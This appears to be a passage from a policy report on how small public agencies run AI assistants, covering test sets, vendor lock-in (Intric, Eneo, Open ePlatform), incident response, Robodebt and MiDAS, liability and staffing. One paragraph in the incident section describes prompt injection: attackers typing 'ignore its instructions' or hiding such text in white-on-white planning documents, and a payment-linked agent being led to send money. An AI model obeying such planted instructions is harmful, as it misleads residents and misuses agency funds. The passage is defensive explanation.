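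An agency can also save time by narrowing what the assistant does. If it answers questions about fees but responds to anything about appeals with a phone number and a link to the official page, most of its remaining subjects are low-stakes, and the yearly total falls back towards 73 hours. The clerk should keep ten or so appeal questions in the test set, worded the way a worried resident might ask them, and check after each model change that the assistant still declines to answer them.

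The schedule is useful only if the results lead to a decision. Before launch, the agency should write down which failures require a correction and which require switching the assistant off. A single wrong appeal deadline might be enough to switch it off, whereas an incomplete answer about library hours can wait until the vendor's next update. New York's weekly reports identified several high- and medium-priority problems in the summer of 2025, and the chatbot was still online at the end of the year.

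## Vendor lock-in and the cost of leaving

A town can use a test set to find out whether its assistant has got worse, but it may have to change suppliers to get a better one. Lock-in is dependence on one supplier that makes leaving costly enough to weaken the agency's bargaining power. Economists call the cost of leaving the switching cost, which includes all the money and staff time an agency spends to replace one supplier's assistant with an equally good one from another.

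Suppose leaving would cost a town S, and the town expects to use an assistant for another T years. A rival that charges d less each year is worth moving to only if

d × T > S.

The current vendor can therefore charge up to S/T a year more than the rival before the town gains by leaving. If S is $12,000 and T is three years, that is $4,000 a year, or two-thirds of a $6,000 subscription. The vendor could instead keep its price and let the service get worse by an equivalent amount.

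### Where switching costs come from

Documents are the easiest to move, because the town has its own copies of its fee schedule and ordinances, and a new vendor can index them. The town will have more trouble moving what staff created inside the product, such as corrections the clerk typed into a settings page, or past conversations. A vendor might hand over a year of conversations as 3,000 separate PDF files, leaving the town with no easy way to find every answer about fence permits.

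People usually write an assistant's instructions by trial and error on one model. If the old model left out the business fee, for example, someone may have added a line telling it always to give both fees. A new model might follow that line too literally and mention business fees in an answer about library fines. The vendor may also treat the instructions as its own property, so the town leaves without them. Leaving becomes harder when employees build their own assistants. Intric, a Swedish company that sells an AI platform to public bodies, advertises more than 10,000 "AI-agents created". A customer that left would have to rebuild the ones it still needed.

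When an agency changes vendors, someone has to rebuild and test each link to a permit or payment system, and that system's supplier may charge for its part. An assistant that only reads web pages avoids this cost.

Staff habits also make it harder to leave a vendor, even when the product is good. In AIAW Podcast's *Navigating AI in Public Sector*, Intric's chief executive, David Wallén, claims that retention is 20 times higher in organisations that roll out Intric than in those that roll out Microsoft's Copilot. If this vendor-supplied figure is even roughly right, Intric's users like the product and many would object to losing it.

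If an AI assistant comes bundled with a town's office software, dropping it may save nothing, so the full price of a rival product would be an added cost. Large agreements can also hide what an assistant costs. In *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, Brennan (2024) told the city council that New York had contracted with Microsoft for its business chatbot under a master agreement outside the public record, which left the financial details unclear. She was testifying for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

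Procurement rules add delay, though small agencies may face less of it than large ones. Wallén says that Swedish public bodies can buy directly, after asking perhaps three suppliers, if a contract is worth less than SEK 700,000 (roughly $70,000) a year. Larger purchases need a public tender. He argues that tenders suit goods that don't change, such as school chairs, but work badly for software that should evolve. He has an interest in easier sales, but a tender that lists every feature of the current assistant does favour its vendor.

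### The vendor and the model provider beneath it

A town with a managed service depends on its vendor and, through the vendor, on a model provider. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the town may lose the chat window, the index and the logs, although other vendors can still offer the same model. If the provider withdraws the model, the vendor can usually connect a different one. The town keeps everything else, but the system's answers may change.

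Protecting against one of these losses may not protect against the other. Wallén says that Intric offers models from many providers and does not switch them without the customer's knowledge. A customer could therefore change models easily but still find it hard to leave Intric. A town could also control all its own software but send every question to a single model provider.

Model providers now retire models after little more than a year. Anthropic offered Claude Sonnet 4 on its own platforms for just under 13 months, and OpenAI will retire GPT-5 in December 2026, after 16 months. At that rate, an agency with a five-year contract would go through four or five models, usually with two to six months' notice of each change. Rerunning its test set at each forced change would at least give the agency regular practice at the hardest part of changing vendors, judging whether a new assistant is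 as good as the old one.

An agency can also lose access to a provider without the usual notice. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to switch and told the rest to stop at once. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March, so agencies that had already switched had to decide whether to switch back.

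An ordinary contract would not have prevented this, because the dispute was not about how well the models worked for most of the agencies. The order did not apply to towns, but a town could still have lost the model if its vendor also sold to federal agencies and dropped the model for all its customers. The cheapest protection is to have the vendor name a second provider's model in advance and run the town's test questions on it once a year.

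### What went wrong with Open ePlatform

Some of the best evidence on lock-in among small public bodies comes from Sundsvall, a Swedish municipality of about 100,000 people. In the early 2010s, it worked with four neighbouring municipalities to develop Open ePlatform, software for online forms and applications, with EU funding. They released it under an open-source licence, which lets anyone read, use and change the code. The company that had written most of the code then sold the software as a hosted service. About 200 public bodies, nearly all municipalities, came to use the platform.

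Any company could legally have offered the service, but by 2024 only one did. Persson and Linåker (2024), in *Soft-lockins in Public Sector Acquisitions of Open Source Software-solutions*, call this soft lock-in, meaning that the licence permits competition but only one supplier knows enough to offer the service. The study does not name the platform, but the details match Open ePlatform, which the same researchers discuss in a set of slides. Persson and Linåker interviewed eight people, including the supplier's founder. Persson works for Sundsvall, so the study is not entirely independent.

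Another company that tried to enter the market in 2019 found too little documentation, no clear record of the outside components the software relied on, and no automated tests to show whether a change had broken something. A municipality with its own developers reached much the same conclusions in 2022.

The municipalities' own purchasing made them more dependent on the existing supplier. Tenders typically required a bidder to have between two and twenty earlier customers for the platform, and only the existing supplier had any. As contracts neared their end, municipalities tended to extend them instead of inviting new bids. Potential competitors were also reluctant to submit code because the existing supplier would review it. At a 2018 meeting, users said that small municipalities sometimes seemed to get lower priority than large ones.

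The supplier disputed much of the criticism. Its founder told the researchers that it had improved the documentation on request in 2019 and then heard nothing until 2022. The founder also said that it tested the software internally and that nobody had ever asked it to review a competitor's code. The supplier considered the municipalities responsible for maintaining the shared code. Linåker and Persson largely accept this in their slides, *Municipal collaboration on Open Source Software*. They conclude that the supplier had "done nothing wrong" and that the main failure was the public sector's lack of active steering.

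Most users were also content with the platform, which they considered more stable and secure than many other municipal systems. They found the supplier competent and helpful, and feared a change would make things worse. Persson and Linåker treat this satisfaction as a cause of lock-in, and it does discourage new suppliers. But for a small municipality with no developers, a reliable service may be worth slower improvements.

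### How Sundsvall and Ånge left Intric

Sundsvall tried to avoid the same problem when it bought an AI platform by requiring in its tender that the whole product be open source. The start-up Inoo Labs and a partner won by offering to expand an early product for individual users into a system for a whole organisation. Inoo Labs developed the platform, Intric, over about 18 months, while Sundsvall set the requirements and used the software in its daily work. Ånge, a nearby municipality of about 9,000 people, also took part. When Intric's code was first published in November 2024, Sundsvalls kommun's *AI-plattformen Intric släppt som öppen källkod* said that the municipality was putting extra effort into documentation and openness so that the platform would not become as locked in as Open ePlatform.

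In 2025 the two municipalities left Intric anyway. Sundsvalls kommun's *Eneo* gives four reasons:

- A single company controlled the source code.
- Parts of the code were closed, and the company intended to keep them closed.
- Other companies could not compete on equal terms.
- The company had renamed itself Intric AB, which tied the shared platform's name to its own business.

According to the same account, the complete source code came out in spring 2025, which is hard to reconcile with closed parts. The company may have kept later or commercial additions closed.

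Wallén's description of the business in the podcast suggests how Intric might defend its choices. He and his co-founder sold language software before starting Intric, and they built the company at first without outside investment, partly because public bodies want suppliers with a sustainable business. By 2026 it had about 30 people and had carried out more than 50 public-sector projects. Wallén says the company declines some tenders because meeting their requirements would mean building things that are bad for it in the long term. A company with that many customers has good reason not to let one municipality direct its product. To attract investors, it also needs something competitors cannot copy, and in February 2026 it announced that it had raised €3.8 million. Sundsvall's wish for an open market was reasonable, but it was probably never compatible with the company's equally reasonable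 wish for a product that competitors could not copy.

The municipalities could leave without the company's permission because the licence on the Intric code let them copy it and develop it separately, which programmers call a fork. They publish their version, Eneo, under version 3 of the Affero General Public License, because the Intric code used that licence or a compatible one. Version 3 lets anyone copy, run, change or sell the software, but anyone who changes it and offers the result to users over a network has to make the changed code available to those users. The licence did not entitle the municipalities to the company's engineers or its closed additions, and they stopped using the Intric name.

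Sundsvall had learned from Open ePlatform to demand open code and good documentation. One company still ended up in control of Intric, but the lesson made leaving easier. Sundsvall and Ånge had left Intric within about a year of its first public release, whereas Open ePlatform's users agreed in 2018 on steps to open the market to other suppliers and still had only one supplier six years later.

### Who maintains Eneo in 2026

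Sundsvall and Ånge took on most of the work that a vendor normally does, including developing new features, fixing security faults, connecting new models and writing the documentation. The municipalities also provide a discussion forum, a chat service and a planning tool for other public bodies. In February 2026, Eneo's code page listed 14 contributors and 276 recorded changes, but it did not show how many contributors still worked on the platform regularly.

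A clerk could not install Eneo without technical help. It needs a web application, a database and software that manages background tasks, and each organisation has to adapt the sample set-up to its own security rules and network.

According to Sundsvalls kommun's *Eneo*, employees in the two municipalities use the platform in care services, schools, administration and an electricity network company. Other municipalities have also started using it, though Sundsvall does not say how many. Together they have formed a user association that has a board and no suppliers as members. The platform works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, or with models on an organisation's own computers. By 2024 it could also run models in Sundsvall's own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, though a municipality that uses Eneo this way still relies on Microsoft.

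Any company may host or develop Eneo on the same terms, but that was also true of Open ePlatform. Linåker and Persson note in their slides that Sundsvall spent two years publishing reusable software components and that nobody contributed to or forked them. Eneo has done better, since other municipalities have adopted it. But if few outside developers join, Ånge will have exchanged dependence on a company for dependence on a larger neighbour. That neighbour shares Ånge's aims but has no obvious duty to keep the platform going if its own priorities change.

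Denmark has a sturdier arrangement. Most of its 98 municipalities belong to OS2, an association that takes over the copyright in shared software and has a technical committee to look after each project with its vendors. Municipalities still buy development and support from companies. If a body like OS2 had owned Intric's copyright and name from the start, the company would have found it much harder to take control of either. According to *Open Source AI er på vej ind i kommunerne* (2026), a sponsored article in Computerworld, Aarhus and other OS2 members are developing OS2ai, an open-source assistant for public employees, partly to avoid becoming more dependent on American technology companies. OS2ai is too new to show whether the model works for AI.

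Public bodies that chose Intric so far have a supplier that is still operating and growing. Intric (2026) announced in July that it had won a contract to supply the Swedish Government Offices with both a cloud service and installation on the government's own computers. It also has pilots in German towns. Customers may still face higher prices or worse terms because one company controls the code.

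### Ways to make leaving cheaper

Export rights cost almost nothing if the agency asks for them before it signs the contract. They should cover documents, conversations, corrections and the instructions written for the agency, all in a format that ordinary software can open. Even with these rights, an agency may not discover that the files are unusable until it leaves, so it should ask for a sample export during the trial and open the files itself.

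**A portable test set** is probably the best value. The agency needs one for monitoring anyway, so the only extra step is keeping the questions, correct answers and sources in its own spreadsheet instead of the vendor's software. Alaska's courts could put their 16 probate questions to any rival product. Without a test set, an agency has to compare the assistant it already knows with a rival's sales demonstration.

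Open-source code protects an agency if its vendor closes or changes direction, and Eneo shows that municipalities can use this protection. But Sundsvall had developers and experience from an earlier project. Open ePlatform is the better guide for an agency with neither, because the same kind of licence made little practical difference there for a decade. A small agency should therefore give much more weight to whether a second company already supports the product than to the licence alone.

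An agency cannot keep a retired model unless it is an **open-weight model**, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so an agency that loses its host can move to another without changing models. Wallén estimates that equally capable open models arrive six to nine months after the leading American ones, a delay that hardly matters for answering questions about permit fees. But if a town ran a model on its own computers, it would have to do the work it had been paying a vendor to do. Swedish public bodies avoid this by sharing the hosting of open models in Svea, and a town could also choose a vendor that rents open models from a hosting company.

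**Rehearsed switching** means practising part of a move to another vendor before it is necessary. In about half a day each year, a clerk could request an export, check that it opens, and try twenty test questions on a free trial of a competing product. No study seems to have measured whether rehearsals help agencies leave, but a rehearsal would reveal an unusable export while the vendor still wanted the agency to renew.

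Legal switching rights help agencies that are too small to negotiate. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers most cloud services, including rented software. Contracts can require no more than two months' notice to start switching. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, but can extend this to as much as seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unworkable. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, but a contract can still include a penalty for ending early. The law entitles customers to their data and to help with the move, but the agency is still responsible for any work to adapt instructions written for the old model and retrain staff. American towns have no equivalent federal right and depend on their contracts.

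### When accepting lock-in costs less

Avoiding lock-in can cost a small agency more than lock-in itself. Even Sundsvall does not insist on open source everywhere. According to Sundsvalls kommun's *Öppen källkod och öppna lösningar*, the municipality uses good standard products if they have an open architecture, and considers openness most important for strategic components such as its digital infrastructure. By that standard, openness would matter less for a chatbot that answers questions about library hours.

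The table estimates how much staff time a town that pays $6,000 a year for an AI assistant would need to change vendors, with and without preparation. A prepared town already has a test set for monitoring, and once a year it saves an export and an up-to-date copy of its instructions.

| Task | Unprepared: hours | Prepared: hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recover and tidy documents and conversations | 30 | 10 |
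| Rewrite instructions and settings | 20 | 10 |
| Write test questions and grade the candidates' answers | 70 | 20 |
| Retrain 15 employees | 30 | 30 |
| Run the purchase | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **200** | **120** |

At $40 an hour, the unprepared town spends $8,000 on staff time and the prepared one $4,800. Each also pays the new vendor $3,000 for setup and $1,000 for the two months when both assistants run. Leaving therefore costs $12,000 without preparation and $8,800 with it.

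If the yearly export and copying take four hours, they cost $160 a year, or $800 over five years. They save $3,200 if the town changes vendors once, so they are worth doing if the chance of a change within five years is more than 25%. The chance is probably that high, because vendors and prices change so quickly in this market. Preparation also helps a town that never leaves, because with three years to go it reduces the amount the vendor could overcharge from $4,000 a year to about $2,900.

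Running an open-source platform alone would cost the town about $23,000 a year, assuming it takes a technician one day a week (about 400 hours a year at $50 an hour) and $3,000 for hosting and model use. That is $17,000 a year more than the $6,000 subscription, or $85,000 over five years. Even if this reduced the cost of leaving to zero, the town would have to change vendors more than seven times in five years to recover the money.

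The result changes if agencies share the platform. If 50 towns split $150,000 a year in staff costs and each paid its own $3,000 for hosting and model use, each town would pay $6,000 a year, the same as the subscription. The towns would then be independent of the vendor at no extra cost, if they could agree on what to build.

These sums leave out the harm that a poor assistant does to residents while the town arranges a replacement. If buying the replacement takes six months and the assistant gives wrong appeal deadlines, the town should switch it off without waiting for a new vendor.

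## Responding when an assistant fails

Switching off a faulty assistant keeps it from misleading more residents, but the agency still has to find those it has already misled, put things right where it can, and make sure the fault is fixed before turning the assistant back on. An incident is any event in which an assistant causes or nearly causes harm, exposes data or becomes unavailable. In a small agency, the staff who handle incidents have other duties and work only office hours.

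### Four kinds of incident

An assistant can give wrong advice for weeks because nothing appears to be broken. Agencies often first learn of it from a resident who has already acted on the advice, though journalists sometimes find the problem first. When reporters asked the chatbot of Cal Fire, California's fire agency, whether crews had contained a 4,293-acre fire, it gave a "latest" update that was six days old, according to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). The reporters found no incorrect answers in their tests, so checking only for false statements would have missed the problem.

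An assistant can expose data by showing one resident's details to another, which a resident may report. The vendor can also expose data by leaving stored conversations open to the internet. The agency cannot see the vendor's storage, so it will probably learn of this from the vendor, a security researcher or the attacker.

Attackers can also manipulate an assistant by telling it to ignore its instructions. They can type this as a question or hide it in a document the assistant will read, such as in white text on a white page of a planning application. A chatbot that answers only from public pages can reveal little confidential information, and the agency may first learn of the attack from an embarrassing screenshot. An agent with access to the payment system could send money, and the agency might not notice until it next compares its accounts with the bank records.

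Outages are easy to spot if someone checks the assistant. If a chatbot stops working at 5pm on Friday, a town that opens at 8am on Monday may not find out for 63 hours. The fault may also be in the connection between two suppliers' systems. Palo Alto, California, launched its assistant in December 2025, and Route Fifty (2026) found it offline within weeks because of a "technical disconnect" between the chatbot's vendor and the city's website provider. Each supplier can reasonably blame the other in such a case, so the agency has to bring them together.

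### A wrong benefits deadline

Suppose a county offers a $300 grant towards winter heating, and applications close on 31 October. On 12 October the vendor rebuilds its index, and the retrieval software starts returning last year's page, which gives the deadline as 30 November. For three weeks the assistant tells people the wrong deadline.

On 2 November a resident comes to the counter to apply for the grant, learns that it has closed, and shows the clerk the assistant's answer. The clerk asks the assistant the same question and gets the same wrong date. If the clerk only apologised, the assistant would keep giving that date, so counter staff need a standing rule to report any wrong answer about a deadline, money or a legal right to someone who can switch the assistant off.

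**Switching off.** The clerk should switch off the assistant without waiting to learn the cause. Some products can block a single topic, but switching off the whole assistant is safer because it may be using last year's pages for other benefits too. The clerk should also ask the vendor to save the conversations, index and settings before repairing anything, because the repair may overwrite the evidence.

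**Finding the people affected.** The clerk reads all 60 conversations about heating since 1 October, because a search of the logs for "30 November" would miss answers such as "the end of next month" or "you still have plenty of time". The reading takes about three hours. The last correct answer came on 9 October and the first wrong one on 12 October. Forty-five people got the wrong date.

The logs may not show who those people were. If the assistant rejects questions that contain contact details, as GOV.UK Chat does, the county cannot contact most of the 45. The county can instead look for late applications, forms that residents started but never submitted, and people who received the grant last year but have not applied this year.

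The benefits system may already show some late applicants as refused. Staff have to reverse those refusals and delete any note that the applicant missed the deadline, in case another programme relies on it. They also have to take down last year's page. They should ask whether employees used the same assistant to answer phone calls, because the chatbot's logs will not show what a caller heard.

The county writes to everyone it can identify. It also posts a notice on its website and at the counter. The notice lists both dates, the three weeks in question and what to do now.

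The simplest way to compensate people is to accept applications from everyone until 30 November, the date the assistant gave. Requiring proof would exclude people who kept no screenshot. If a third of the 45 would have applied, the late grants cost $4,500. If 15 people who never used the assistant also receive grants, the total is $9,000. The county may need the state's permission if state law sets the deadline.

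Before the assistant goes back into service, the clerk retests it by asking about the deadline in ten different wordings, three times each. If the fault still affected one answer in ten, 30 attempts would have about a 96% chance of revealing it. The clerk then reruns the whole test set, since the repair may have broken something else, and adds the heating question to the set.

Much of this work stays with the agency whichever way it obtains its assistant:

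| Step | Managed service | In-house staff | Shared service | AI limited to staff-checked work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the error | Agency, or vendor if it runs the agency's test questions | Technologist's tests or counter staff | Central team for common faults, agency for its own dates | Employee who checks the draft |
| Switch off | Agency or vendor | Technologist or a trained clerk | Agency or central team | Employee stops using the tool |
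| Find the people affected | Vendor exports logs, agency reads them | Technologist searches logs, benefits staff read them | Central team searches logs, agency reads its own | Agency searches letters and case files |
| Correct records | Agency | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Notify and compensate | Agency, which may recover costs from the vendor | Agency | Agency, perhaps with shared wording | Agency |
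| Repair and retest | Vendor repairs, agency retests | Technologist repairs, a colleague retests | Central team repairs, both retest | Agency corrects the source and rechecks drafts |

A vendor cannot reopen a grant or reverse a refusal, and neither can a consortium unless it also runs the benefit. An agency should therefore decide before launch which of its employees will do this work, even if it has bought everything else.

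### When nobody kept the logs

Without logs, the county cannot tell when the error began. It has to go back to the last time anyone saw a correct answer, perhaps a monthly test on 1 October, and assume that every later answer was wrong. It also cannot tell whether to expect five late applications or 500. The county can still reopen the grant for everyone, because that doesn't require knowing who was misled. A general offer like this cannot help a tenant who missed an appeal deadline and has already lost their home.

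Logs also have to last until the harm appears. A resident who heard the wrong date on 12 October might not try to apply until late November. If the vendor deleted conversations after 30 days, it would already have deleted that one. GOV.UK Chat keeps its conversations for 12 months, which is a reasonable period for a grant that people claim once a year.

### Why one agency cannot cover the night

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, because an employee on a 40-hour week is on duty for about 1,750 of the year's 8,760 hours after holidays, sick leave and training. At $80,000 per employee, a county would spend $400,000 a year to watch an assistant that costs $6,000, and most nights would pass without an incident.

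An automatic shut-off is much cheaper. A program that checks an assistant's key answers every night can also close the chat window when one is wrong. In the heating case, this would have limited the damage to about two people instead of 45, if the program's list of questions had included the deadline. It could also close the window if a reply contained something like a Social Security number, or if the number of questions suddenly jumped.

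Harmless differences in wording can cause false alarms. If the program asks 20 questions a night and each has a 1% chance of failing this way, at least one will fail on 18% of nights, or more than once a week. The program could shut the assistant off only when the same question fails three times in a row, but a fault that affects half of the answers would cause three failures in a row on only one night in eight. A good compromise is to message the clerk after a single failure and shut the assistant off after three in a row.

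The checking program can also stop without anyone noticing, so the chat window should stay open only while the program keeps reporting that the assistant has recently passed its checks. If the program stops, the window closes and residents see a phone number.

For incidents that a program cannot handle, the agency can rely on a vendor's night staff or share a team with other agencies. Fifty agencies splitting the $400,000 would pay $8,000 each, still more than the subscription, while 200 would pay $2,000 each. A vendor that already has engineers on call can probably provide this cover for less. Those engineers can recognise an outage or an attack, but they cannot know the heating deadline. The contract should let them switch the assistant off without first reaching anyone at the county.

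### What an incident notice clause should cover

A vendor that finds a fault needs to tell its customers, but a contract clause that covers only security breaches would not require it to report that an assistant gave a wrong deadline. A small agency should ask for a clause that also requires notice of wrong answers about dates, money and legal rights. The clause should cover faults found at other customers too, since the same software may be giving local residents bad answers.

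Notice periods add up along the supply chain. If the model provider has 72 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor has another 72 hours to tell the county, the county may not hear of a fault for six days. In the heating example, about 13 more people would get the wrong date in that time. The vendor's period should therefore be shorter, perhaps 24 hours, and start when the vendor suspects a fault, because confirming one can take days. The clause should also require the vendor to preserve the logs. Notices should go to a mailbox and a phone number that at least two employees check, in case the clerk is on holiday.

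### Working without the assistant

A web page and a phone line are usually an adequate fallback for a chatbot. But a cyberattack can take down both, so an agency should also be able to work from a printed list and paper forms for several days.

Britain's benefits department took systems offline on 27 November 2026 after a cyberattack, and claimants were still locked out of online services on the fourth day, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026). The prime minister told MPs that AI had enabled the attack, citing the attack's speed. As a fallback, the department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines. It said regular payments were continuing, although some claimants reported missed or late ones, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). A small town doesn't have 600 employees to move,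 so it needs outside help.

An attack in Texas in August 2019 is a closer comparison. Ransomware, which locks files until the organisation pays a ransom, hit more than 20 local governments at once, most of them small. The attackers got in through a company that managed the governments' IT. State and federal teams went to the affected places, and within about a week the state had cleared every site to begin rebuilding, though some took longer to return to normal. Relying on a shared supplier exposed many towns to the same attack, but outside teams also did work that the towns could not have done alone. An agency should find out in advance whom to call and whether that help depends on a paid membership.

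### How long Robodebt continued after the warnings

A quick response also depends on officials being willing to stop a system they know is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years after the warnings began. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, it divided each person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

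Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$500 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden income. Recipients had to disprove this, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, or face a debt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

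A royal commission later investigated, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not fit the law. In September 2016 the scheme grew from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, a number of cases that staff had previously taken a year to review. The letters omitted the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. By January 2017 the news media were widely reporting debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the commission concluded that the scheme "should then have been abandoned or revised drastically".

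The system ran for almost three more years. Officials ignored tribunal rulings against averaging, and when a law firm drafted advice in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, they left the advice unfinished. Outside oversight also failed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system followed the law, and ministers cited that report against their critics. An official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The government didn't stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after two court challenges and advice from its most senior legal adviser.

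In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt victims, and the total cost has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Parts of the eventual repair are worth copying. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia* reports that the benefits agency said it would contact people whose debts relied only on averaging and advise them about freezing repayments while it reassessed the debts. A smaller agency should also stop collecting disputed money while it reviews the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way for people to challenge automated decisions, published rules that independent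 experts could examine, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. A town can improve staff reporting at almost no cost.

### False fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency launched an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of yes-or-no rules, and one rule treated an unreturned questionnaire as fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the system sometimes failed to send the questionnaire or sent it to an online account the person no longer used.

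People accused of fraud had to repay their benefits plus a 400% penalty. A legal group sued in April 2015, saying that the system fined people without any human oversight, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015). The agency disabled automatic fraud decisions on 28 August 2015 (*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, 2020). Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the state knew what MiDAS was doing and let it run. The vendor recalled that officials waited until newspapers had covered the story before telling it, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now." Penalties and interest had increased a state fund from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, so the agency had a financial reason not to examine the system closely.

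A full review reversed 85% of 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people, with $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The 93% error rate given in many accounts comes from a review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The refunds came too late for many people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes and cars or went bankrupt. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement in January 2024, after almost nine years in court. Kohl adds that the agency still treated a false accusation as final if the person had missed the 30-day appeal deadline, even if the notice had gone to an old address. A county that corrects an assistant's error should therefore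 also waive any deadline that people missed because of it.

### How an assistant's errors differ

Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules, so the same facts always gave the same result. Once Michigan accepted that a rule was wrong, it could review every case the rule had affected. An assistant may give two residents different answers to the same question. Asking it again does not show what it told someone last month, particularly if the provider has since retired the model, so the logs are usually the only record.

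The older systems also made decisions and took money. A chatbot only gives advice, which some residents will ignore or check, so its errors should usually do less harm. An agent that issued fines or stopped payments would be much closer to MiDAS. Robodebt and MiDAS, like Phoenix, are extreme cases, so they don't show how long an ordinary error lasts.

These cases do show that detecting errors is not enough, because journalists, lawyers and the people affected had pointed them out well before either government acted. A small agency's chatbot rarely raises money or affects a minister's reputation, so it should be easier to switch off, but New York's stayed online for almost two years after The Markup exposed its errors. An agency can reduce the delay by authorizing one named employee to switch the assistant off without further approval, and by requiring a manager to give written reasons for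 switching it back on before it is repaired.

### Reporting duties and liability

The law covers exposed data more fully than wrong advice. Every American state has a law on notifying people about data breaches, and European rules generally give an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. No general federal law seems to require an American town to report a chatbot's wrong advice. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the obstacles to monitoring, and experts repeatedly asked them for guidance on tracking incidents. Without shared information, one town is unlikely to hear about a fault that another has already found.

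The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including those public bodies use to judge who qualifies for benefits. An agency that uses one (a "deployer" in the Act) must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

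The high-risk category probably covers a chatbot that assesses whether a person qualifies, but not one that only states a deadline. The heating error could therefore deprive residents of a grant without triggering any of these duties.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice, the airline's chatbot had told a passenger whose grandmother had died that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot", and awarded a partial refund, interest and fees. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* points out that the ruling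 has no force in American courts, but warns that a local government could face a similar dispute, for example with a resident who builds a second home in the backyard after a city chatbot gives wrong advice about permits.

That resident might have a weaker case than the airline passenger, because courts are reluctant to let an official's mistake override a law. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former US Navy welder relied on the Navy's outdated advice about how much he could earn while receiving a disability pension, and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court refused to restore them because Congress had not authorised the money. The ruling concerns federal funds, but state courts are also often reluctant to hold local governments to wrong advice.

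If state law closes the heating grant on 31 October, a court might refuse to make the county pay people who applied late because they followed its assistant's instructions. The county could still compensate them from its own funds and might then try to recover the cost from the vendor. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $6,000, that would cover the 15 late grants but only a small part of the loss to one family evicted after the assistant gave it the wrong appeal deadline.

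## How many staff each arrangement needs and whether agencies can hire them

The county's own employees did most of the work of correcting the heating-grant error, and agency staff also have work to do in ordinary weeks. Whether a small agency can run an assistant safely depends on how many hours this work takes and who has time to do it.

### Seven jobs that remain

None of these jobs needs a full-time employee in a small agency, but each needs a name beside it.

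| Job | What the person does | Who could combine it with other work | Can it come from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Decides what the assistant may do, and can switch it off | Clerk or department head | No |
| Keeper of source documents | Removes old versions and tells the tester when a fee or deadline changes | Whoever publishes each department's pages | No |
| Tester | Reruns the test set and reads samples of answers | Counter staff or the document keeper | Partly, for model updates and common questions |
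| Contract manager | Tracks renewal dates, notices and access to logs | Owner or finance officer | Partly, through a joint buyer |
| Security contact | Controls accounts and receives the vendor's warnings | Existing IT technician | Mostly |
| Privacy contact | Decides what data staff may enter and how long to keep it | Records officer or attorney | Advice can, the decision cannot |
| Complaints contact | Logs wrong answers and makes sure that someone corrects them | Counter supervisor | No |

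Two people could cover all seven in a small town, and at least two are needed to allow for holidays. Whoever changes the assistant should not be the only person who tests the change, because people tend to test for the faults they had in mind when they made it.

Many agencies already employ someone for the administrative jobs. Of 96 English councils that answered a Local Government Association (LGA) survey in late 2024, 87% had an information governance officer, who could act as the privacy contact. Only 21% had a data scientist.

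### Three staffing budgets

The budgets below cover an ordinary year after launch for a town of 20,000 with a drafting tool, a county of 150,000 with a public chatbot, and a state court office with a legal-information assistant. They exclude the launch, which took Alaska's courts more than 15 months.

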